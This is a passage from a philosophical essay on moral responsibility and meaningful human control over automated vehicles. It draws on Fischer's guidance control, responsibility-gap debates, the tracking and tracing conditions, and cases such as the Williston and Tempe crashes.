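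In *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, Fischer (1999) follows the philosopher Peter Strawson in taking a morally responsible person to be a suitable target for attitudes such as resentment, indignation and gratitude, and for the blame or praise that goes with them. Moral responsibility differs from legal fault. An insurer may have to pay for a crash even if no one has a reason to resent the insurer.

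### The learner and the instructor

*Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (Fischer, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of control using the example of a driver who decides to turn right, turns the wheel and guides the car round the corner. She has *guidance control* because she actually steers the car, and *regulative control* because she could have made it go left instead.

In a second case, her car has dual controls, and an instructor beside her would take over and turn right if she showed any sign of going another way. She turns right exactly as before, and the instructor does nothing. She still has guidance control, which Fischer calls controlling the car, but she no longer has regulative control, which he calls having control *over* it.

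In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that moral responsibility requires only guidance control. If the learner turned right in order to splash a pedestrian, the fact that the car would have gone right anyway would be a poor excuse, because she knew nothing of the instructor's plan and it had no effect on what she did.

The driver could still have tried to turn left. Fischer removes this option by using a type of case that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt invented in 1969. In Fischer's version, a man named Jones thinks carefully and votes for Gore. Unknown to him, a device in his brain would have made him choose Gore if it had detected that he was about to choose Bush. The device never acts, so Jones seems responsible for his vote even though he could not have cast a different one.

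Some philosophers reply that Jones did have an alternative that matters, because he could have avoided voting for Gore *of his own will*. Keith Wyma compares this with learning to ride a bicycle while his father ran alongside, ready to catch him. Wyma could not have fallen, but he could have wobbled enough to need catching, and because he didn't, the ride was his own achievement. Fischer answers that Jones would have escaped responsibility only by accident, since the device would have acted before he chose anything. He finds it hard to see how the mere possibility of such an accident could make Jones responsible. Both sides accept that Jones is responsible but disagree about why.

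Automatic emergency braking is similar to Fischer's instructor. A driver may brake for a pedestrian in a car that would have braked by itself a moment later. She could not have hit the pedestrian, but stopping was still her doing. In the earlier example, the emergency system disconnected the steering wheel and swerved left just as the driver turned the wheel left. She could not have changed the outcome either, but she lacked guidance control because her steering had no effect. The two cases therefore do not differ in whether the driver could have produced a different result.

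### Responding to reasons

Guidance control requires that the action come from a mechanism that is *moderately reasons-responsive* and is the agent's own. Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean only the way the action comes about, such as deliberation or habit. The test for reasons-responsiveness is to hold the mechanism fixed and ask what the person would do if there were good reason to act differently.

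A man drives too fast in heavy rain because he is late for a film. *Strong* reasons-responsiveness requires that, if he had a sufficient reason to slow down, he would recognise it and slow down. This is too demanding as a condition of responsibility, because he could escape blame by being weak-willed. *Weak* reasons-responsiveness requires only one possible situation in which he has a sufficient reason to slow down and does so for that reason. This is too easy to satisfy, because a man who would slow down for a purple lorry but saw no reason to do so for children or fog might meet it.

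Moderate responsiveness demands more of a person in recognising reasons than in acting on them. The man must recognise reasons in a reasonably coherent pattern, so he has to understand that rain, fog and children all count in favour of slowing down. But he only has to be capable of acting on at least one reason to slow down. If he would slow down for a police car, he meets this requirement, and his lateness does not excuse him.

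The second requirement, ownership, excludes people who respond to reasons only because someone has hypnotised them or secretly stimulated their brains. *Precis of My Way* (Fischer, 2010) argues that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for acting from it. They have to believe, based on evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly react to them for it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person cannot blame the coin, because they knowingly relied on chance.

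Many philosophers have objected to the role this theory gives to people's beliefs about themselves, and to its low standard for acting on reasons. Fischer says he could give up both features and keep his main claim that responsibility does not require regulative control. The Delft group also needs that claim, since its tracking and tracing conditions adapt the two requirements to people who act through machines.

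### Drivers who do nothing

Drivers who supervise automation usually go wrong by failing to act, so a theory of control also has to cover omissions. In one of Fischer's examples, John sees a child struggling in the sea and walks on because he can't be bothered to help. He doesn't know that sharks in the water would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer concludes that John is responsible for not trying to save the child but not for failing to save the child.

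On his account, a person has guidance control of such a failure if the failure to move comes from the person's own responsive mechanism and the outcome is sensitive to that failure, so that moving would have changed what happened. John meets the first condition but not the second, because of the sharks.

The same reasoning applies to two drivers who are both looking at their phones when lane centring fails. One car drifts out of its lane over several seconds, and an attentive driver could have corrected it. The other leaves its lane in half a second, before even an attentive driver could respond. Both drivers are responsible for not watching the road, but only the first can be responsible for the car leaving its lane.

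At Williston, the outcome was probably sensitive to what the driver did. A driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked hard could have stopped from 74 mph in less than six seconds, well within the time this driver may have had. It is harder to say whether his inactivity came from a responsive mechanism, because the investigators never learned why he wasn't paying attention. He had guidance control of his failure to brake if he was reading and would have looked up for a good enough reason, but not if he had lost consciousness, and the car's log cannot distinguish between the two.

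### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

People sometimes seem responsible for a harm although they had no control when it happened. In the standard example, which Fischer and Tognazzini use, Dan gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are too slow. By then he couldn't avoid it. But he could control whether he got drunk, and everyone knows, or should know, what alcohol does to driving. His responsibility for the death therefore *traces* back to the choice to drink. Tracing works only if the person had control at the earlier time and could have foreseen the likely results.

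In *The Trouble with Tracing*, Vargas (2005) objects that the second requirement often fails. In one of his cases, a middle manager named Jeff is rude and insensitive when he tells long-serving employees that they have lost their jobs. At 15, Jeff deliberately made himself a jerk because he thought it would attract girls. His rudeness is now so ingrained that, according to Vargas, he no longer controls it. Jeff seems responsible for how he treated the employees, but no 15-year-old could have foreseen it. Vargas concludes that philosophers must give up tracing, revise the epistemic condition, or accept that people are responsible less often than we think.

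Fischer and Tognazzini reply that Jeff only needed to be in a position where he could have foreseen treating some people badly as a result of becoming a jerk. He didn't have to foresee the employees or the job, just as a drunk driver doesn't have to know whom he will hit. They also doubt that Jeff has lost control, since even habitual jerks can usually restrain themselves. Vargas considers a revised case in which the young Jeff thinks his new behaviour is cool and doesn't notice its bad side. Fischer and Tognazzini answer that Jeff should still have expected the behaviour to hurt people, even if he thought of it as cool.

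Their reply works well for drink, but less well for automation. A commuter with a new Level 2 car may watch the road carefully for the first month and be answering messages by the sixth, without ever having decided to become inattentive. Like the revised Jeff, she may think of the change as something good, such as getting used to the car. The dangers of drink are common knowledge, but it is mainly researchers and manufacturers who know that a reliable system tends to erode attention, so she might fairly say that she could not have foreseen even the broad outcome.

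Warnings weaken this excuse. Regardless of what George McGee could have known when he first used Autopilot, being repeatedly locked out of it before the Key Largo crash gave him good reason to know that he was not supervising it properly.

Tiffany, a more radical critic, argues in *Transferred Culpability and the Problem of Voluntary Intoxication* that blame for drinking should not transfer to the later harm at all. He defends the principle that a guilty state of mind must coincide with the wrongful act, and thinks cases of extreme intoxication are better understood in terms of causing harm. On such a view, Dan could be fully to blame for getting drunk before driving, but the death he caused would not add to his blame. Two commuters who were equally careless about watching the road would then seem equally blameworthy, even if only one hit someone.

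### The responsibility-gap argument

Tracing helps only if somebody made a suitable earlier choice. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be no such person when machines learn, because these machines keep changing as they interact with their surroundings and people can hardly predict or control them. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes the resulting dilemma, in which society must either stop holding people responsible for what learning machines do or stop using the machines. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* applies Matthias and Sparrow's shared position to a self-driving car that hits someone.

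For automated driving, the argument has two premises, a conclusion, and a further claim that makes the conclusion troubling:

1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if they had control over what led to it, either at the time or earlier, and could have foreseen it.
2. In some crashes of automated vehicles, nobody meets these conditions.
3. So nobody is morally responsible for those crashes.
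4. Yet somebody ought to be.

Suppose a robotaxi hits a man carrying a large mirror across the street at dusk because its software mistook the reflection for open road. The passenger was asleep, and the car sent no request to a remote assistant. The engineers had tested the software thoroughly, and the regulator had approved it on good evidence. All of them can honestly say that they did not foresee the collision and could not have prevented it.

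Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that such cases also have causes other than learning. A vehicle's behaviour may depend on its manufacturer, several software suppliers, data from other drivers, a standards body and a licensing agency. Large bureaucracies created similar difficulties long before machine learning, and political theorists call this the *problem of many hands*.

### Responsibility without direct control

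Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin reject the idea behind the first premise in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015). They agree that it would be unfair to blame users for failing to intervene in a car that needs no supervision. But everyone who uses such a car knowingly exposes other people to a small risk, and luck determines whose car hits someone. Users could therefore share responsibility for the risk and pay for the harm together, through a tax or compulsory insurance.

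Someone who believes there is a responsibility gap can accept the scheme and still say that it does not close the gap. The man with the mirror would receive compensation, but nobody would be to blame for his injuries, and he could hardly resent a premium spread over a million users. The proposal answers the argument only if sharing the costs is the kind of responsibility that somebody ought to have.

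People can also voluntarily take on some moral responsibility for things they are not to blame for, as Nyholm, Lang and a colleague recommend for those involved with medical software whose workings are hidden. A robotaxi company could do the same by accepting responsibility for the crash and answering the injured man's questions. But companies have the least reason to volunteer when the crash is most damaging.

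The second premise is easier to attack. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm argues that automated cars act as part of collaborations that people start, supervise and manage, not as independent agents. A Level 2 driver is a supervisor, and a company that monitors its cars and updates their software is a manager. Makers choose the training data, decide how much testing is enough, and can take the fleet off the road, so they have a great deal of indirect control even when nobody is steering.

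Matthias could answer that managing a fleet is very different from foreseeing a man with a mirror. But by Fischer and Tognazzini's reply to Vargas, the engineers did not have to foresee the mirror to satisfy the epistemic condition. It is enough that they could have foreseen that their software would sometimes misread unusual objects, and they certainly could have. This does not yet make them blameworthy, since every carmaker for a century has foreseen that some of its cars would kill people. Makers deserve blame if they took an unreasonable risk, for example by putting the car on the road at dusk without testing how it handled reflections. The responsibility gap is then limited to crashes in which everyone took reasonable care, which are probably much rarer than Matthias's argument suggests.

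### Whether a gap would be bad

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller question the claim that somebody ought to be responsible. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), a paper about weapons, they argue that the crucial question is whether a technology redistributes risk fairly. If robotaxis made the streets much safer for everyone, including pedestrians, a rare death that was nobody's fault might be an accident like any other.

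Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this approach "deflationist" and think it overlooks what blame does. People who can always avoid blame have less reason to work hard at safety, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. Those who have been wronged also have nowhere to direct their resentment, which may lead them to look for a scapegoat. The first two objections are partly about incentives and money, so strict regulation and insurance could answer them even if no one were blameworthy, but the third is harder to answer with these measures.

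In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. He argues that responsibility takes several forms and that our practices are flexible enough to cope with new technology, since some of them can even be directed at the machine. For example, we can demand an explanation for what a robotaxi did and correct the software so that it does better. Critics will say that the corrected machine still doesn't understand what it did to anyone. *Responsibility gaps and technology* traces such disagreements to an older question about how much attitudes like resentment matter to responsibility. Correcting the software leaves something out if those attitudes are essential, but it may be enough if responsibility is mainly a way of improving behaviour.

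In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome when every option involves a serious moral loss. Answering for such a choice is a heavy burden, and leaving the choice to a machine could relieve people of that burden. The argument is reasonable for tragic choices, but very little of driving involves them. The cars at Williston, Tempe and Key Largo failed to respond properly to something in front of them. They were not choosing between victims, and it is hard to see why anyone should be relieved of answering for such failures.

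### Four kinds of gap

The disagreement arises partly because "responsible" has several meanings. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility, each of which can be missing when people act through automated systems. They illustrate the second with a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis, and the third with a government that relies on private software. The examples in the table come from driving.

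| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly be blamed for a harm | Everyone involved in an avoidable crash has a legitimate excuse |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions and reasons to one another | An engineer cannot tell the victim's family why the car didn't stop |
| Public accountability | Public agencies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | A regulator approves a car on the basis of tests that outsiders cannot examine |
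| Active responsibility | Awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | Managers consider only the technical benefits of a system |

The distinctions help in judging proposed remedies. Software that can explain its decisions would help the engineer talk to the family but would not make a careless manager more careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "technical solutionism" for the belief that better technology can solve the whole problem. They also criticize proposals that rely on liability law alone, because a rule about who pays does not change how people understand their jobs.

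In the fourth gap, unlike the others, people have a responsibility but neglect it. Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks before the Tempe crash is a plausible example. "Gap" may be too lenient a term here, since neglecting a duty is an ordinary reason for blame. But engineers and managers can do more about this gap than about the others before anyone is hurt.

### Gaps in control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue in *Artificial agents* that we should stop talking about responsibility gaps, which they consider incoherent and a distraction from the real problem. The charge of incoherence is plausible if "responsible" means blameworthy throughout the argument. If nobody could have foreseen or prevented a crash, blaming anyone would be unfair, so it cannot also be true that somebody ought to be blamed. If somebody should have prevented it, that person is blameworthy and there is no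 gap.

*Artificial agents* proposes the term *control gaps* instead. A control gap is a mismatch between the causal control an artificial agent exercises and the moral control it should have or at least imitate. A robotaxi that drives past a school bus with its stop sign out has complete causal control of its wheels and brakes, but it doesn't respond to the reason for stopping, which any competent driver would recognise. This gap exists whenever the car is on the road, whether or not a child is crossing. The paper lists four ways to close such gaps: making artificial agents into moral agents, giving people meaningful control over them, safety engineering, and social control. Only the last three seem realistic for cars at present.

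The new term, "control gap", is more useful to engineers, who can look for such a gap before a crash, than to an injured person who wants an explanation. Veluwenkamp later kept part of the older idea of a responsibility gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) divides responsibility gaps into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

The older argument can also be repaired by reading "somebody ought to be responsible" as the claim that the people who set up the system should have made sure that someone could prevent the crash and knew it was their job. This claim can be true even if nobody is to blame for a particular crash, and designers can act on it. It is also close to what the Delft group means when it asks for human control.

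### The moral crumple zone

A system can also have the opposite fault, in which people blame someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her examples in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

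The clearest case on the road would be an investigator blaming the driver of a following truck in a tightly spaced platoon for failing to brake in time. In Fischer's terms, the collision would not be sensitive to the driver's failure to act, just as the child's death was not sensitive to John's.

Rafaela Vasquez is a more difficult case. An attentive operator would probably have had time to brake or swerve, and nothing suggests that she was unable to look up from her phone. She therefore had guidance control of her failure to watch the road and deserved some blame, but she may have received too much of it. Tempe resembles a moral crumple zone because she alone received criminal punishment, although Uber's decisions had also contributed to the crash.

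A moral crumple zone can hide a responsibility gap. When a carmaker instructs drivers to watch the road at all times, it formally makes them responsible for every failure of its system. If most people cannot keep watching for hours while the car drives well, the instruction makes drivers easy to blame without giving them much more control.

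## Meaningful human control and its two conditions

Critics of autonomous weapons worried that soldiers, like drivers of automated cars, might have to answer for a machine they barely control. An officer might press a button whenever a computer recommended an attack, understand very little of what was happening, and take the blame for whatever the weapon hit. The term "meaningful human control" first referred to what such an officer lacks.

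### From weapons to cars

The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in the debate about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Its two premises were that a machine applying force without any human control is unacceptable, and that a person who simply presses "fire" when a computer prompts them, without clearly understanding the situation, does not have substantial control. In *Meaningful Human Control*, a 2016 briefing paper for the organisation, Roff and Moyes treated "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the concept still needed a collective definition, and they encouraged states to help define it. According to Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, the factors they considered essential include predictable technology, accurate information for users and enough time for people to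 intervene.

In November 2019, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the consensus goes no further, and that even supporters of meaningful human control disagree about what it requires.

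The philosopher Scott Robbins argues that "meaningful human control" has more meanings than its users notice. "Meaningful" may describe the human, who must then be qualified, or the control, in which case a supervisor needs enough time and information to use it. It may also refer to the things that matter in life, which people should not leave to machines. "Human" could mean the designer, the operator, the person affected or the government. Robbins wants designers to consider all of these meanings, and doesn't try to find a single correct one. His analysis is a good reason to define the phrase, but it is less of a problem for a theory that already does, such as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's from 2018, which sets two necessary conditions.

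### The tracking condition

A system meets the *tracking condition* if it is demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. This must hold no matter how many devices and layers of software separate a person from the final effects.

The condition adapts one part of guidance control, the requirement that the way a person makes decisions be responsive to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza were concerned with what goes on inside one person, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this requirement to everything through which people act. In driving, that includes the car, its software and the people who design and use it.

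They also borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a person knows something only if their belief *tracks* the truth, so that they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Applied to a car's detection of pedestrians, this gives two tests:

- If a pedestrian were in the road, the car would register one.
- If no pedestrian were in the road, the car would not register one.

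A system can have a good record and still fail the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A car that recognised pedestrians by the stripes of the crossing would have the same fault, which might go unnoticed until someone crossed the road elsewhere.

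The condition requires the system to track the facts and to change its behaviour when the relevant people's moral reasons change. Neither requirement has to be met perfectly, and designers may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

The definition leaves open whose reasons count, as long as they are human. A car that prevents its driver from speeding can still satisfy the definition if it responds to the legislature's reasons instead. Engineers can also satisfy the definition by changing the road. A car that can't interact safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control in a lane that cyclists can't enter.

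### The tracing condition

The *tracing condition* concerns the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system. At least one of them must

- understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them, or react to them morally in some other way, because of what the system does and the role they occupy.

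The tracing condition comes from the ownership requirement of guidance control, under which people take responsibility for their own way of deciding. It is wider than that requirement because the responsible person may be someone other than the driver. Philosophers trace a drunk driver's responsibility to the same person's earlier decision to drink, but here the tracing may lead from a driver to an engineer. The condition is also weaker, because the responsible person only has to be in a position to see themselves as a fair target of blame, whereas Fischer and Ravizza require that they actually do.

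The same person must meet both requirements. In a military example, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group has half of the necessary understanding, so nobody satisfies the condition. The same split can easily occur between carmakers and drivers.

Tracing also creates duties before anything goes wrong. Airliners have systems that steer them away from other aircraft, and pilots may override these systems in some situations. Van den Hoven argues that pilots should check beforehand, or have others check, whether the equipment will let them do what they ought to. The designers must then make such checks reasonably easy. By that standard, a carmaker has already neglected a duty when it sells a car if it makes it hard for owners to find out when lane centring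 will fail.

### The proximity scale

To apply the tracking condition, designers need a way to sort the many reasons that bear on a single movement of a car. Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio proposed a *proximity scale*, which orders reasons by how closely they influence what the system does. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023) later applied the scale to city traffic. The table lists some reasons for a car to turn right, with the most proximal at the top.

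| Reason | Who typically has it |
|---|---|
| To steer right now | Driver |
| To leave the motorway at this exit | Driver |
| To get home | Driver or passenger |
| To be rested and do well at work tomorrow | Driver or passenger |
| To keep traffic safe and orderly | Designers, road authorities, society |

Distal reasons are usually more complex than proximal ones and cover a longer period. The plan to get home includes the intention to take a particular exit, which includes the intention to steer. Whether a reason is more proximal or distal depends only on its place in this order, not on the absolute time between the reason and the action. A vehicle on Mars may respond to a steering command from Earth about 14 minutes late, but the command still expresses the most proximal reason for what the vehicle does.

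The scale draws on three philosophers. Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished the intention in an action, such as opening a door on purpose, from the further intention with which someone acts, such as stealing, and from an intention not yet acted on. She thought such concepts serve mainly to make sense of what people do, not to identify its physical causes. Michael Bratman showed how plans coordinate people's actions over time and limit what they can consistently intend later. Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms are reasons too, since they coordinate behaviour much as plans do. His contribution extends the scale beyond Michon's levels, which describe only the driver's own tasks.

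### Speeding to a hospital

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate how a car might use the scale with two rules:

1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that the first rule allows, respond to the most proximal.

Suppose a man is driving his daughter, who is bleeding badly, to a hospital 20 km away. The road is empty and the limit is 80 km/h, but he presses the accelerator to reach 120. His most proximal reason is to go faster now. His intention to take the shortest route and his plan to get her treated are less proximal, and society's speed limit is the least proximal. His wish to go faster conflicts with the limit, so rule 1 excludes it. Rule 2 then selects the shortest route, and the car drives there at 80 km/h, which takes 15 minutes instead of 10.

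Many people would object that the law sometimes excuses speeding in an emergency. A principle that protects life is more general than a speed limit, so it is more distal on the scale. That night it conflicts with the limit, so rule 1 now excludes the limit as well. But as written, the rule still excludes the father's wish to go faster, because that wish conflicts with the more distal limit. The remaining reasons settle the car's route but not its speed.

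A small fix is for the car to start with the most distal reason and work towards the most proximal, rejecting any reason that conflicts with one it has already accepted. It would accept the protection of life, reject the speed limit, and then accept the father's wish, provided that driving at 120 did not put more lives at risk.

The repaired rules still work only if the car receives the information that the girl is bleeding. An emergency button would provide it, but people who were merely late would also be tempted to press the button. It may be better to let the driver override the limit and to record the override, so that he has to justify it afterwards.

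Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer their rules only as an example, and accept that others might give more weight to individual freedom. In one of their stories, a tired man tries to drive past an accident. His car disables the controls, pulls over and tells him to get out and help. They say they are not necessarily campaigning for such cars, but the story shows how much power the rules give to whoever lists the distal reasons.

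### The Williston crash under both conditions

In the Delft group's analysis of the 2016 crash near Williston, the car tracked the driver's proximal reasons well. If he had braked, it would have slowed down, and when he wanted Autopilot to steer, it did. It did not track his more distal plan to arrive safely, because it failed to respond to the truck. It also did not detect earlier that he was unable to intervene, so it never switched to another strategy, such as slowing down and stopping. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account of how people can oversee AI systems, likewise emphasises that a system can track proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to track distal ones.

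Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that the car could have stopped after the driver ignored its warnings. This would probably not have saved him, because he had touched the wheel soon enough to reset each warning. The car would also have needed a better measure of his attention.

Tracking can also fail without automation. The Delft group counts the driver as part of the system, so when a daydreaming driver in an ordinary car hits a truck, the system has failed to track his own plan to arrive safely. The difference between this crash and one in an automated car has to come from tracing, because the driver of an ordinary car has had years to learn what it will do and knows who will answer for it.

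For tracing, the group looks mainly at the driver. He may not have had the training to supervise such a car, and may have been unaware of his own limits as a supervisor. The name "Autopilot" may also have encouraged him to overestimate the car. The manufacturer knew more about the system's limits but assigned responsibility to drivers in its terms and conditions. The group concludes that tracing was probably poor, and that the driver was therefore not fully responsible.

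This diagnosis is plausible, but it is stricter than the condition, which requires only one suitable person anywhere in the chain. Tesla's engineers understood what the sensors could not detect, and they could surely understand that people might blame them for a fatal crash, whatever was written in the manual. The condition, read literally, was therefore met at Williston. The condition would support the group's verdict only if it required a suitable person for each task on which safety depends, including watching the road.

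### More automation and more control

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude from the scale that more automation can mean more human control. A car that had recognised the truck and braked would have done more of the driving itself and carried out its driver's plan more faithfully. The same is true of the proposed platoon whose trucks leave automatically when the leader's route no longer suits their own drivers.

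Ezio Di Nucci makes a related argument about delegation in *The Control Paradox*. People often introduce technology to improve their control over a task, and then fear losing control to it. Di Nucci distinguishes controlling something from having control of it, and delegating control from ceding or losing it. A woman who takes a robotaxi home can be said to delegate control, since she gives up the steering but still decides where to go and can end the ride. The driver at Williston was closer to losing control, because he had left the driving to a system that could do only part of it and nobody was doing the rest.

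The evidence on supervision limits this conclusion, because better automation can relax drivers so much that they miss more failures than before. Although the car then tracks the driver's plans better on most days, the driver and car together track them worse when the automation fails. More automation gives people more control when it also covers the failures they can no longer be expected to catch, which is much harder to engineer than good steering on a normal day.

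### Whose reasons, and which

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, objects that the tracking condition is ambiguous between motivating and normative reasons. A *motivating reason* is what moves someone to act, usually a belief together with a desire. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of an action. Suppose a driver pulls out to overtake because he thinks the road is clear, but a dip hides an oncoming motorcycle. He has a motivating reason to overtake, but the motorcycle is a strong normative reason not to. A car that tracked his motivating reason would help him overtake despite the motorcycle.

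Veluwenkamp argues that the condition must concern normative reasons, because guidance control does. A drug addict acts on a desire for the drug and a belief about how to get it, so she responds to motivating reasons all the time. But she can't respond to the facts that count against taking the drug, so we doubt that she is in control. Intentions and plans, which make up much of the proximity scale, are mental states and may be mistaken. Veluwenkamp would keep the scale but put normative reasons on it.

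This correction creates a new problem. Many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that normative reasons are *agent-neutral*, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everybody. The motorcyclist's life is then as much a reason for the software designer and the regulator as for the driver. If the car holds back, we can't tell from its behaviour whose reason it is tracking, so tracking can't identify who is responsible. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* accepts that this is a real problem for any version of the theory that bases responsibility on tracking alone.

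Defenders of the theory could deny that all normative reasons are agent-neutral, but that would commit them to one side of an old dispute in ethics. They could also return to motivating reasons, but they would then need a justification other than guidance control. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible.

An example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven supports this choice. A commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, and it carries out the unlawful attack she wanted. They count both conditions as satisfied because the weapon responded to her reasons, however bad. They regard meaningful control as necessary but not sufficient for good behaviour. If tracking means responding to normative reasons, the weapon failed the tracking condition, yet the commander is plainly to blame. Her responsibility must then come from what she understood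 about the weapon and her role. The drawback of Veluwenkamp's solution is that tracking becomes a test of whether a machine behaves well and no longer shows that a particular person controls it.

His distinction also doesn't settle who decides which reasons are relevant. It keeps designers from treating every wish as a command, but people also disagree about what the facts require. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that two people can accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a car meets it. For automated cars, they give priority to the traffic rules set by public authorities, along with some unwritten conventions of the road. That is a reasonable starting point because road users can vote out legislators but not programmers, though programmers will still have to decide the many cases that legislators didn't foresee.

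### Control without direct causation

Mecacci and colleagues hold that meaningful human control depends on people's reasons guiding a machine, not on people acting on it directly. A designer or policymaker may therefore control a car even with very little causal influence on its movements. An engineer may reply that control requires causal influence.

A robotaxi that brakes for a child illustrates what is right about the reply. The passenger wants the car to brake if the child is there, but not otherwise. The car's behaviour matches her reasons in both situations, but only because she and the car are both responding to the child. To test whether she controls the braking, we have to change her reasons while keeping the road the same. The car would still brake if she wanted to drive on, which is desirable but means that she doesn't control the braking.

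The engineers who decided when the car should brake pass this test, since a different decision would have produced a different car. So do legislators, if the engineers were following a law. Their influence is causal but slow, and it passes through other people. An engineer who leaves the company no longer controls the car they helped shape, but a successor who can issue an update does.

The theory therefore requires causal influence, though the influence need not be direct. This requirement also answers Robbins's point that a machine could satisfy the tracking condition with no human involved in the particular decision. He is right, so a match between the machine's behaviour and good human reasons is not enough, and somebody's reasons must also have influenced that behaviour.

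### The dilemma of mixed traffic

Automated cars share city streets with ordinary drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and they have trouble predicting one another. Mecacci and colleagues take three strategies for dealing with this problem from the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, and examine the drawbacks of each.

| Strategy | Example | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Automated cars imitate people | The car speeds where most drivers do | Safety, democracy, accountability |
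| People adapt to automated cars | Speed limiters for drivers; devices that buzz to warn pedestrians | Freedom, dignity, justice, privacy |
| People handle the difficult moments | The car returns the steering to its driver near a crowd | Safety during transitions, innovation, free time |

Allowing automated cars to imitate human drivers' common violations would let programmers legalise speeding, although voters never gave them that authority. A human driver who crosses a solid line to avoid a collision can justify it afterwards as necessary and proportionate, but there is no such justification for copying violations because they are common. Making people adapt to automated cars protects the law, but it is unfair to pedestrians, who did not choose to share the street with these cars.

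Both of these strategies assume full automation and take moral control away from somebody. The third strategy settles for partial automation and returns operational control to the driver, who may be unable to use it in time and may then become a scapegoat. Mecacci and colleagues think this dilemma rests on a false choice between automation and human control. They would instead ask who should control each part of the traffic system, when, and in what sense.

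Their example is a zebra crossing. Pedestrians are at the bottom of a hierarchy, with vehicle users above them, then designers, and the road authority at the top. The system responds to the lowest group whose reasons are compatible with those of all the groups above it. Normally the pedestrian crosses and the cars stop. If a driver refuses to stop, the car overrides him. If a pedestrian stands on the crossing just to hold up traffic, priority passes to the vehicle users, who may honk or drive carefully around the pedestrian, but the car will not hit him.

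This is a sensible way to run a crossing, and it handles the malicious pedestrian better than any of the three strategies alone. Mecacci and colleagues aim for an optimal compromise and do not claim to eliminate every drawback. A driver who loses control at the crossing is still subject to the kind of enforcement used in the second strategy, though most people would accept it there.

The tracing condition fits the example less well. They infer from it that designers must make sure the system never responds to the reasons of people who lack the knowledge and awareness of a proper controller. A five-year-old on the crossing lacks both, but the car must still stop. The theory can explain this if the car stops because of what adults have decided. In that case, the system protects the child, but the child doesn't control it, and the same may be true of most pedestrians.

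The crossing also depends on the car's ability to tell a person who is blocking traffic on purpose from one who has stopped because of chest pain. Mecacci and colleagues reply that the traffic system as a whole has to respond to reasons, so the car doesn't need human-level intelligence. Physical constraints and clever road design can provide some of that responsiveness. A raised crossing, for instance, slows every car, whether or not its software can tell the two people apart.

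That reply works for speed, but road design can't be used to distinguish between the two people standing still. Researchers are trying to address this problem with software. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, express people's reasons as mathematical functions that a car can use to compare possible paths. *CARE-Drive* (2026) proposes a way to test whether models that process both images and language respond to explicitly stated reasons when they make driving decisions. Such a model can respond to stated reasons and still be unable to discover unstated ones, and a pedestrian with chest pain is unlikely to state his reason.

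Until cars can make such distinctions, designers can limit where the cars operate. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) uses the term *moral operational design domain* for the conditions within which a system should track people's reasons. When a car leaves that domain, control and responsibility should pass properly to a person. On a busy street this could happen within seconds, so the person would have to be ready before the car detected that it needed help.

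## Assessing meaningful human control in vehicles and drivers

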